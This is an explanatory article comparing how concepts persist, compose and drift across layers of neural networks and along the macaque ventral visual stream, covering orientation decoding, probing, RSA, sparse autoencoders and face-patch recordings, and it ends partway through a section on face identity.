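# How concepts change from layer to layer in neural networks and in the ventral visual stream

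## Layers, cortical areas and what it means for two of them to share a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers and passes them on. A network that classifies photographs starts from pixel values and ends, often dozens of layers later, with a score for each category. The brains of monkeys and humans also process images in stages. Signals from the eye pass through the ventral visual stream, a chain of regions at the back and along the underside of the cortex. Damage near the end of this chain can leave an animal able to see but bad at telling complex objects apart.

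In both systems, early stages respond to simple things such as edges, and late stages respond to things like faces and cars. The stages in between are much less well understood. Suppose a middle stage carries information about stripes. The next stage might carry the same information, in the same form or a different one, or combine it with other information to detect zebras. Its activity might also change in a way that nobody could have predicted from the stage before. To tell which of these happens, a researcher first has to decide what makes a concept in one stage the same as a concept in another, and there are several reasonable ways to do that.

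### The ventral visual stream

Signals from the retina first reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. From V1 they travel through the areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. The evidence for this order, as DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, lay it out, comes from wiring and from timing. Every cortical area has six sheets of cells. Forward connections leave from the upper sheets of one area and arrive in the fourth sheet of the next, while feedback connections start in the lower sheets and avoid the fourth. This pattern repeats from area to area, so anatomists can tell which way is up. (Anatomists call these sheets "layers", which invites confusion. The counterpart of a network's layer is a whole area, such as V4.)

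The first responses in each area come about 10 milliseconds after those in the area before it, and a first wave of image-selective activity has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. The latencies that *Adventures into terra incognita* (Kreiman, 2018) tabulates from anesthetized macaque monkeys average 66 milliseconds in V1, 82 in V2 and 104 in V4. The 100-millisecond figure for IT comes from other experiments, so comparing it with the V4 average doesn't show that IT responds before V4. Latencies also vary widely within an area. Some V1 neurons respond after 30 milliseconds and others take more than twice as long, so the fastest neurons in V2 can fire before the slowest in V1.

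Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the order in *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*. They recorded 8,794 units (signals from single neurons or small groups of them) in V1, V2 and V4 while two macaques looked at 1,000 natural photographs. Responses started and peaked first in V1, then in V2, V4 and IT.

Receptive fields grow from V1 to IT. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. In V1 it can be less than one degree across, and one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. DiCarlo and colleagues cite three studies of IT that found average sizes of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees, with a wide spread around each.

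The stimuli that drive the neurons change too. V1 neurons respond to bars and edges of a particular orientation. Many V2 neurons also respond to contours that are not physically there, such as the sides of the triangle seen between three notched discs. V4 neurons are sensitive to color and, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, to the curvature of an object's boundary. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, which are often hard to describe briefly. One neuron that DiCarlo and colleagues present as typical responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 objects, and nothing obvious explained which ones.

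Describing the ventral stream as a one-way chain is a simplification. Kreiman describes massive signals running from higher areas down to lower ones, and *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* describes an open dispute over whether human object recognition is hierarchical at all beyond the first few stages. The downward signals matter for following a concept upward because information found in V4 200 milliseconds after an image appears may have come from IT.

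### Layers in artificial networks

For most of the 2010s, the standard program for recognizing images was the convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters, which are grids of weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero (ReLU). The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and each filter in the next layer reads from all the channels. With three-by-three filters, which are common, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch of three by three pixels, a unit in the second on five by five and a unit in the third on seven by seven, or more if the network shrinks the grid between layers. Receptive fields grow with depth here too, but the network's designer fixes the growth in advance.

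Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, work differently. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are word fragments in a text or square patches in a picture, and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to this vector twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what has accumulated after layer $\ell$, leaving aside a rescaling step:

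$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two modules in layer $k$. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 9, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

The sum also gives all layers one coordinate system, since they all read from and write to the same list of numbers. In a plain convolutional network, channel 12 in one layer doesn't correspond to channel 12 in the next, because they come from different filters. Residual convolutional networks also keep a running sum, but their coordinates carry over only across consecutive layers of equal width.

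### Concepts, features and directions

A concept is a property of the input, such as "striped" or "face", that a layer or brain area carries information about and that people can usually name. A feature is a single variable that a researcher extracts from a layer's activity. It can be the output of one neuron or one entry in a learned dictionary, and it may not correspond to anything with a name.

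Other authors define these terms differently. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, reserve "feature" for representations that are meaningful and interpretable. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no natural human description, and require that a feature both predict its concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. That requirement is sensible if the aim is to control a model, but inconvenient for comparing two depths, because it puts into the definition something we should test by experiment.

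Geometry makes the comparison easier to picture. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe a state space with one axis for each neuron or unit, in which the response to an image is a point. In the simplest model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as their starting point, that point is a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

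The number $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for this image, and the vector $w_i$ is the feature's direction. A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. If a layer represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some of their directions are not at right angles, and a measurement along one of these also includes a small contribution from the others.

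### Four tests of sameness

A researcher might consider a feature at one depth the same as a feature at the next because the two share a direction, an activation profile (the list of values that a feature takes over a fixed set of inputs), a causal effect on later stages or a human label. A pair can share some of these properties without sharing the others.

In a layer with only two units, the feature "amount of stripes" might lie along (1, 0). Four images with stripe values 0, 1, 2 and 3 then produce the activity (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). In the next layer the feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the same images produce (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4). The usual measure of agreement between directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the direction has changed.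 But projecting the second layer's activity onto its own stripe direction gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 again, so the feature has the same activation profile in both layers.

Ignoring the change of direction still leads to wrong readings. Suppose the first layer also represents brightness along (0, 1), and the second represents it along (−0.8, 0.6). An image with stripe value 2 and brightness 1 then sits at (2, 1) in the first layer and at (0.4, 2.2) in the second. In the second layer, reading along the old stripe direction gives 0.4, a mix of stripe value and brightness, while reading along the new direction still gives 2. The whole space has rotated by about 53 degrees between the two layers, so someone who knows the rotation can convert any reading from one layer to the other.

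Whether a cosine of 0.6 is high depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions that is about 0.71, so a cosine of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of several small transformers, it is about 0.036, and 0.6 is nearly 17 times that. The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activity often concentrates in a few of them. This pushes up the cosines of unrelated features, so it is safer to measure the chance level on the network's own features.

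The direction test needs a shared coordinate system, and two cortical areas do not have one. The axes of V4's state space are V4 neurons, and the axes of IT's are IT neurons. An experimenter who recorded 200 neurons in each area could compute a cosine between a V4 direction and an IT direction, but the result would depend on the order in which the neurons were listed. The same is true of two layers of a plain convolutional network. In both cases, one can fit a map from one space to the other and use it to carry the direction across, but the result then depends on how good the map is.

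Activation profiles avoid the problem because any two features can be measured on the same images, even if one comes from a monkey and the other from a computer model. But the comparison depends on which images are used. If every striped thing in the set is a zebra, a stripe feature and a zebra feature will have nearly the same profile, and telling them apart would take an image of something else with stripes, such as a shirt. Brain recordings are also noisy. Neurons fire differently each time the same image appears, which lowers the correlation between units even when they match perfectly. Bao and colleagues kept only units with a split-half reliability above 0.4, which means that the profile from one half of the trials correlated at more than 0.4 with the profile from the other half. Two units that barely passed would correlate at only about 0.4, using half the trials for each, even if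 their profiles without noise were identical. A raw correlation of 0.4 between V4 and IT units could therefore reflect a poor match or a perfect one, depending on how reliable the units are.

A causal test changes one feature at a time, for example by deleting or amplifying it, and measures the effect further on. This gives stronger evidence, but the results can still mislead because the rest of the system reacts to the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a song region in the zebra finch. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, yet birds that lose it permanently later recover, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. When researchers delete attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount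 that varies with the input. Two features can also have the same effect on the output while doing different jobs. If a network needs both stripes and a horse shape to identify a zebra, deleting either feature stops it from identifying one.

Human labels are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. Researchers typically look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and write down what those images have in common. Two features labeled "curve" may respond to different curves, or may respond differently to images that nobody looked at. The problem is worse in the cortex because, as Kreiman points out, a neuron's tuning need not fit any short verbal description. The best evidence we can realistically get that two features share a concept is that their response profiles match over a broad set of images and that intervening on each has matching effects.

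### What three common tools can show

Linear decoding, which researchers who study networks call probing, is the main method in both fields. Researchers fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ to a layer's activity $h$ so that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ indicates, for example, whether an image contains a face. They then test the decoder on images not used in the fitting. Work reviewed by DiCarlo and colleagues found that a few hundred randomly chosen IT neurons are enough to identify objects with close to the best possible accuracy, even after moderate changes in position and size.

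If separate decoders succeed at two depths, the concept is available at both. This does not show that the two depths share a feature, because each decoder may rely on a different one. A stricter test applies the first decoder, unchanged, at the second depth. This amounts to the direction test and needs shared coordinates. Another test compares the two decoders image by image. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a shared feature than agreement on easy images, which is expected because both decoders learned from the same labels.

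Everything that IT carries about the image was already in the signals from the retina. Later stages make this information easier to decode by putting it into a form that a weighted sum can use, a process that neuroscientists call untangling. If a linear decoder fails to find a feature at some stage, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share a single dimension. One pushes the activity up and the other pushes it down, and both are so rare that they almost never occur together. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder misses half of the variance.

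Successful decoding also doesn't show whether the system uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized the objects.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their neurons. For each system, the researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of images differ, enters the results in a table, and then compares the two tables. In the invented example below, an early and a late stage both carry two concepts, stripes and animal-versus-clothing, along separate directions. Each cell gives the squared distance between two responses, first for the early stage and then for the late one.

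| | Zebra | Horse | Striped shirt | Plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Horse | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Striped shirt | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Plain shirt | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 |

The zebra is close to the striped shirt at the early stage and close to the horse at the late stage. Over the six pairs, the ordinary correlation between the two stages' distances is −0.04, which suggests no relation, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.5. A low RSA score does not show that a concept has disappeared, because here both concepts are present at both stages and only their relative strength has changed. Without noise, a linear decoder could read either concept perfectly at either stage.

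Conversely, two layers can get a high score even when their directions differ, because rotating a space preserves all its distances. The two-unit layers with the 53-degree rotation would get a perfect score even though every direction had moved. RSA is useful for comparing species because it doesn't depend on coordinates. A comparison that DiCarlo and colleagues cite found strong common structure in how monkey IT and its likely human counterpart represent object categories. But RSA gives one score for the whole arrangement of images, so to study a single concept, a researcher has to choose images that differ mainly in that concept.

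A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for features without anyone naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The first step computes the feature values $f$ from the activity $h$, and the second rebuilds the activity as $\hat h$ from the dictionary directions $d_i$. In the classic version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, with only a few dozen active for any one input.

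Each feature comes with a direction and an activation profile, so an SAE supplies the material for two of the four tests. It does no matching across depth itself. If researchers train one SAE on layer 4 and another on layer 5, feature 412 in the first has nothing to do with feature 412 in the second, and someone has to pair them up. (Crosscoders, which read several layers at once with one shared set of features, exist partly to avoid this step. Transcoders predict what a component of the network will output from what it receives.)

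The same layer can also yield different dictionaries. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can vary between SAEs trained independently, while the subspaces those features span come out much the same. An SAE may also split one of the network's features into several. When a feature at layer 4 has no match at layer 5, the network may have dropped it, or the second dictionary may have divided the same space into different features. A simple control is to train two SAEs on the same layer and count how many features match between them. Two different layers should not be expected to match much better than that. High scores on standard tests do not show that a dictionary has found the network's own features, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

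### Persistence, composition and drift

A concept persists if it remains available at later depths, in the same format or in another. He and colleagues use the example of a cash register, which could add in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and a sum of twelve is the same sum in each. The stripe feature in the two-unit layers persists in this sense, although its direction changes.

In composition, a later concept is computed from earlier ones by a rule that someone can state and test. Suppose stripes $s$ and horse shape $e$ are each 0 or 1, and the next layer computes

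$$z = \text{ReLU}(s + e - 1)$$

The result is 1 only if both the horse and stripe features are present, so $z$ behaves like a zebra detector. But $z$ might instead respond to black-and-white fur. The two rules would give the same result on nearly all ordinary photographs, but different results on a picture of a horse with brown and cream stripes. An intervention can also distinguish them. If a researcher deletes the stripe feature while the network is processing a picture of a zebra, then under the first rule $z$ should drop to 0 and the horse feature should stay the same. Under the second rule, $z$ should not change, provided that the stripe feature plays no part in detecting the fur.

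Drift across depth means that a feature's direction or its meaning changes from one stage to the next. A change of direction can be harmless, as the rotation was, but a change of meaning is more serious. For example, a feature that responded to stripes in general might respond at the next depth only to stripes on animals. Neuroscientists use "representational drift" to mean a gradual change over days or weeks in how the same neurons respond to the same stimulus. This doesn't happen in a trained network with frozen weights, and it isn't universal in the cortex either. Kreiman cites a 2014 study by McMahon and colleagues in which face-selective neurons kept consistent visual responses across months.

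A coherent account of a concept across depth therefore needs a rule that predicts the later concept from earlier ones. The rule must work on inputs other than those used to find it, and it must still work when someone alters the earlier features. Hu and colleagues usefully add that researchers should specify beforehand which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Under this standard, a direction that changes from layer to layer by a known map counts as predictable.

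In a network without randomness, each layer is a fixed function of what came before it, so a rule for predicting it always exists, namely the weights. The interesting claim is that a much shorter rule is enough, such as one rotation for all features or a sum of two earlier concepts. A researcher who fits a very flexible map between two layers may predict the later one very well without finding such a rule.

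In the cortex, by contrast, IT receives feedback and other inputs besides V4, and experiments record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in either area. When the recorded V4 activity doesn't predict an IT response, that response may depend on neurons that nobody recorded.

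## Edge orientation followed from V1 to IT and through convolutional networks

Orientation, the tilt of an edge or a line, is among the best-studied properties in the visual cortex. Every object's outline consists of edges at various orientations, so the areas after V1 depend on orientation at least indirectly. Neuroscientists disagree about whether those areas still represent orientation after combining edges into shapes.

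Efficient coding, the theory that a nervous system should not use neurons to represent the same thing twice, predicts that orientation should fade out along the ventral stream. V1 already represents orientation precisely, so another copy in IT would be redundant. The rival view is that each stage passes on most of what it receives in case a later task needs it, so orientation should remain decodable all the way to IT, perhaps in another format. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions in macaques in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*. Only extreme results would distinguish the two views, though. If decoding accuracy fell by half and then leveled off, the result would fit either one.

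### Decoding gratings from fMRI

The experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The 3-tesla scanner measured voxels, cubes of tissue 1.2 millimeters on a side. V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns much narrower than a voxel, so each voxel contains neurons for all orientations. But the mixture is usually a little uneven, and a decoder can combine the slight biases of many voxels to infer the orientation.

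Two monkeys, R and P, looked at a central dot while striped patterns called gratings filled the screen at a tilt of either 45 or 135 degrees. For each area, the researchers trained a linear classifier on two thirds of the response patterns and tested it on the rest, over 100 random splits. Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Area | Monkey R | Monkey P |
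|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| V2 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| V3 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| V4 | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| TEO (posterior IT) | 63.8 | 57.2 |
| TE (anterior IT) | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| MT (control) | 46.8 | 52.5 |
| LIP (control) | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex (control) | 53.6 | 52.6 |

Accuracy was significantly above chance throughout the ventral stream except in V3 of monkey R, where it fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). It was not significant in any of the control areas outside the ventral stream. About 13% of individual IT voxels also distinguished the two gratings, compared with the 5% expected by chance. So the strong form of the efficient-coding prediction, that orientation is gone by IT, looks wrong.

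The contrast with the control areas is not clear-cut. LIP, a parietal area involved in eye movements, scored 56.6% in monkey R, less than a percentage point below V3. The paper reports two p-values for this result, 0.60 in the text and 0.09 in a figure caption. Many neurons in MT, a motion-processing area, also prefer a particular orientation, so its chance-level score probably reflects the limits of fMRI.

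The paper's title describes orientation as re-emerging in IT, but the accuracies follow this pattern in only one of the two animals. In monkey R they dip in V3 and recover in TEO, while in monkey P they stay high through V4 and then drop by ten points. Results from two animals suggest that IT can carry orientation, but they are not enough to establish how much of it remains at each stage.

The analysis also compared only two orientations, 45 and 135 degrees, so the classifier may have separated them by something other than tilt, such as how the stripes meet the edges of the screen. It could not rely on where the bright bars fell, because the researchers shifted the stripes at random. Training on some orientations and testing on the ones in between would show whether IT has a graded code for angle. Monkey R saw six orientations, but the analysis used only the two diagonals. All the gratings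 had the same stripe width, so the experiment may have missed voxels that respond best to much finer or coarser stripes.

### Whether V1 and IT share a format

Karami and colleagues also measured how widely orientation information was spread across the voxels in each area. They ranked the voxels by how well each one distinguished the gratings on its own, trained a classifier on the ten best and added the others one at a time. They then took the share of voxels the classifier needed to reach 85% of its best performance and subtracted the share that distinguished the gratings significantly on their own. If the classifier needed 40% of the voxels but only 10% were significant, the difference would be 30 percentage points, and many voxels too weak to pass the test alone would have contributed. The difference was small in V1 and V2 and grew toward IT. Weaker signals could explain some of this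 growth, because noise makes fewer voxels significant and means the classifier needs more voxels.

The physical layout changed differently, with fewer clusters in V3 and V4 than in the areas before and after them. When the researchers grouped neighboring significant voxels into clusters, monkey R had 32 in V1 and V2, 13 in V3 and V4, and 18 in IT. Monkey P had 23, 10 and 13. Relative to their region, the clusters in V3 and V4 were also about twice as large as those in V1 and V2, and the clusters in IT were smaller again. The paper compares this pattern to an hourglass. Color and faces, by contrast, both occupy compact patches in IT.

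These results don't show that V1 and IT share a feature. The researchers came closest to testing this when they applied a decoder from one area, unchanged, in another. V1 voxels have no natural counterparts in V4, so they paired each informative upstream voxel with the downstream voxel whose activity correlated with it most strongly while the screen was blank. Of the 15 pairs of areas, only V1 and V2 passed this test in both monkeys, with accuracies of 68.3% and 62.5%. But V1 and V2 share a long border, so some of the paired voxels may have been close neighbors with a common blood supply.

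Karami and colleagues suggest that the later steps transform orientation nonlinearly, or that fMRI is too coarse to follow them. But a linear change would be enough to explain the failure, because pairing voxels one to one cannot undo even a simple rotation, in which every unit of the second layer mixes several units of the first. Orientation persists from V1 to IT in the sense that it can be decoded from both areas, but the experiment doesn't show how to convert one area's format into the other's.

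### Hubs, or just stronger signals

To explain why IT carries orientation information, Karami and colleagues showed the same monkeys pictures of faces, bodies and objects. They sorted the voxels in IT by how many of the three categories each responded to strongly, and measured orientation information as the absolute t-statistic for the difference in response between the gratings. Voxels that responded strongly to all three categories averaged 1.39 in monkey R and 1.79 in monkey P, while those that responded strongly to only one averaged 0.95 and 1.08. Noise alone would give about 0.8, so the voxels specialized for one category carried very little orientation information.

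During blank periods, the activity of the unspecialized voxels also correlated more strongly with the rest of IT and with V1 through V4. The researchers call these voxels hubs and propose that they receive low-level information from earlier areas and distribute it to more specialized parts of IT.

A more mundane explanation is that some voxels give a better signal than others. A voxel that responds strongly to any picture will tend to pass the threshold for all three categories, show a larger difference between gratings and correlate more with other voxels. The results in V4 count against this, because signal quality varies there too, yet category responses showed no link to orientation. Comparing voxels matched for overall responsiveness would help settle the question.

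The same pattern appeared in 17 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers chose networks that score well on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to the primate visual system. In the layer before the output, a unit's responses to the two gratings differed by 0.14 on average if it preferred one category and by 0.18 if it responded to all three (p = 0.004). The measure has a weakness similar to the one that blood vessels cause in the brain data, because doubling a unit's responses also doubles the difference.

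### Single units lose orientation in VGG-16

A network without residual connections gives a result closer to efficient coding. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) showed ImageNet photographs to VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, and recorded the responses of a sample of units from each layer. They estimated how much information each unit's activity carried about the dominant orientation within its receptive field. This information peaked in the fifth convolutional layer, then fell sharply, ending below the level of an untrained network.

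When Muratore and colleagues trained only the first five layers and left the rest random, the information still fell, but not as far. So the architecture causes part of the loss, perhaps through growing receptive fields, and training adds to it. They also cite monkey recordings in which the share of orientation-tuned neurons falls from V1 through V4 to IT.

This is compatible with decoding orientation from IT, because a population can carry information that is hard to detect in any single unit. Suppose that each of 100 units responds 0.1 above its average to one of two gratings and 0.1 below it to the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that reads one unit identifies the grating correctly 54% of the time, and a decoder that sums all 100 units does so 84% of the time.

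"Orientation" also probably means different things at different layers of VGG-16. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer depends on an image patch 24 pixels wide, where the dominant orientation usually belongs to a single edge. In the last convolutional layer, the patch is 196 pixels wide, most of a standard 224-pixel input, and the dominant orientation might come from a horizon or a row of buildings. Part of the decline may therefore come from measuring a different property.

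### How residual connections carry simple features

The running sum in a residual network should make early features easier to keep. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, 2024) studied this in ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They broke the penultimate layer's activity into a dictionary of 10,000 directions, ten per category, and worked backward to see how early each feature was available.

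Their measure of complexity builds on $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only the information that a decoder of a limited kind can extract. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original in the ordinary sense, but a linear decoder would get practically nothing from it. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers fit a linear probe that predicts a feature's final value $z$ from the activity at that layer. With their noise model, the $\mathcal{V}$-information is the variance of $z$ multiplied by $R^2_\ell$, the share of that variance that the probe explains. Complexity is one minus the average over the $n$ layers:

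$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \text{Var}(z)\,R^2_\ell$$

For a feature with a variance of 1 in a network with four layers, if the probes explain 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 of the variance, the average is 0.925 and the complexity is 0.075. If they explain 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the complexity is 0.65. The measure assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy to decode linearly as it can. If an intermediate layer encodes the feature nonlinearly, the score is too high.

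The simple features included lines, blurred backgrounds, and colors such as those of sky and sea. The complex features included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

Each block of the network computes

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell(f_\ell(x))$$

The first term is a copy of the block's input, carried by the residual branch, and the second is the main branch's new computation. Fel and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare both branches with the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. Like RSA, CKA compares how two representations arrange the same images. For the simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block onward, which the researchers describe as "teleporting" the features to the last layer. For the complex features, similarity to the final values increased gradually in both branches.

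Some of this follows from the definition of a simple feature as one that early layers already predict, since early activity must then resemble it. All 10,000 features also came from the penultimate layer, which excludes any that the network computed in the second block and discarded by the tenth. The analysis therefore shows how features that reach the penultimate layer get there, but not how many early features do. The residual branch is also not a perfect copy, because ResNet50 applies learned weights to it wherever the layer width changes. A causal test would remove a simple feature from the residual branch at one block and check whether its final value collapses.

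Karami and colleagues tested 17 networks and reached a nearly opposite conclusion about ResNet-50. In most of the networks, units that responded to all three categories were more sensitive than specialized units to small changes in earlier layers. The trend was reversed in ResNet-50, ResNet-101, CORnet-S and Inception-v4. They suggest that residual updates push successive layers toward unrelated directions and remove low-level information. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that simple features remain decodable throughout ResNet-50. It also doesn't account for Inception-v4, which has no residual connections in its standard form. The measurements don't conflict, however, because the relative sensitivity of two groups of units doesn't determine whether the layer as a whole still carries orientation.

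### Carrying a feature and using it

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give an example of information that can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it. They built small networks with 32 binary inputs, and could recover one of those inputs with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with random weights. IT might likewise carry orientation only because no earlier stage removed it.

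The strength of a feature is also an unreliable guide to its use. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report both a single input and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, but the single input, which was the easier feature, accounted for far more of the variance in the penultimate layer.

How much a network uses a feature is easier to measure in ResNet50 because the final step is a weighted sum, so each feature contributes its value times its weight to a category score. Fel and colleagues found that simple features contributed most by the end of training, and that the most important ones became available at earlier layers as training went on. Complex features mattered less individually, but removing many of them noticeably lowered accuracy.

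The monkeys only had to look at a dot, so their brain scans cannot show whether behavior depends on orientation signals in IT. Older lesion studies cited by Karami and colleagues provide better evidence, because damage to V4 or TE impaired the ability to discriminate orientations. In the TE study, however, the monkeys saw the stimuli one after another, so the damage may have affected their memory of the first one.

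### Position, size and pose

Some object properties unrelated to category become easier to decode along the ventral stream. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo demonstrated this in 2016. They showed monkeys 64 objects at varying positions, sizes and angles, on photographic backgrounds unrelated to the objects. Linear decoders recovered position, size and angle better from IT neurons than from V4 neurons. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) builds on this work.

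This counts heavily against the idea that IT recognizes objects by discarding everything except their category, but it supports the preservation view less directly. V1 neurons respond to the edges of the background as readily as to those of a car, so the car's position is hard to read from a weighted sum of V1 activity. Position becomes easier to read toward IT, which is evidence that the ventral stream computes it rather than merely preserving it. Efficient coding could explain this, because IT would not be repeating anything that V1 had already made explicit. The tilt of a full-screen grating is explicit in V1, so the theory has more trouble explaining why it can also be decoded from IT, even at accuracies around 60%.

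These extra properties need not interfere with recognition. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* reports that V4 represents an object's position orthogonally to several other features, so a linear decoder can read the position without being affected by changes in the others. However, *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that in human cortex, shape information falls as category information rises.

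Researchers cannot easily use networks to determine which of these properties the ventral stream exists to extract. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), networks trained to estimate properties such as position and pose resembled the ventral stream, and their early and middle layers were much like those of networks trained to classify categories.

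## Faces: from single views to identity in the macaque face patches and in networks

Face identity is hard to decode in V1 and gets easier to decode in later areas, the opposite of orientation. Photographs of one person from the side and from the front share few edges, so they produce very different activity in V1, yet people and monkeys can recognize the person in both. At some later stage, the response must therefore depend less on the view and more on who is in the picture.

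Macaques are convenient for finding that stage. Functional MRI shows six small regions in their temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. Their names indicate their positions: PL (posterior lateral) is at the back, ML and MF (middle lateral and middle fundus) are in the middle, and AL, AF and AM (anterior lateral, fundus and medial) are toward the front. All six are in IT, so the steps between them are within what most comparisons treat as a single stage.

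### Eyes and outlines in PL

Issa and DiCarlo (2012), in *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, recorded from PL in two monkeys, mostly at sites where the electrode picked up several neighboring neurons. They showed a monkey's face through a small window that jumped to a new position every 47 milliseconds, and worked out which parts of the picture had raised the firing rate. At 108 of 111 sites, the preferred region was in the upper visual field on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, where one of the eyes was.

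They also built faces from five parts (two eyes, a nose, a mouth and an outline) and showed all 31 combinations. During the first 40 milliseconds of the response, the firing to a combination was about equal to the sum of the firing to each of its parts alone. The correlation between the two was 0.95 after correcting for noise. One eye had the largest weight and the outline also mattered, while the nose, the mouth and the other eye added little.

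A PL site adds its responses to the eye and the outline, so it responds partly to an empty outline. A zebra detector that requires both stripes and a horse shape, by contrast, does not respond when either is missing. An outline with a single eye in the middle, like a cyclops, drove PL about as well as a complete face did. A face missing only the eye in the preferred region drove it weakly, although any person would call that picture a face. A detector for faces and a detector for an eye inside an outline would respond almost identically to ordinary photographs, and only unusual pictures like these can distinguish them.

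The rule holds only briefly. Between 41 and 80 milliseconds after the response began, the correlation fell to 0.59, and a whole face produced less firing than the sum of the responses to its parts. All of these tests used altered versions of one monkey's face, so the weights might differ for other faces.

### From views to identity

Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded from the middle patches (ML and MF) and from AL and AM. They combined ML and MF because the two behaved so similarly. Their pictures showed 25 people, each at eight head orientations: both full profiles, both half profiles, straight ahead, up, down and from behind. For each patch, they correlated the population's responses to every pair of the 200 pictures, which gives the kind of table that RSA uses.

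| Patch | Cells in the table of correlations | Share of cells tuned to identity | Average latency | What makes two pictures similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | 121 | 19% | 88 ms | The same view |
| AL | 189 | 45% | 104 ms | The same view or its mirror image |
| AM | 158 | 73% | 124 ms | The same person, from nearly any view |

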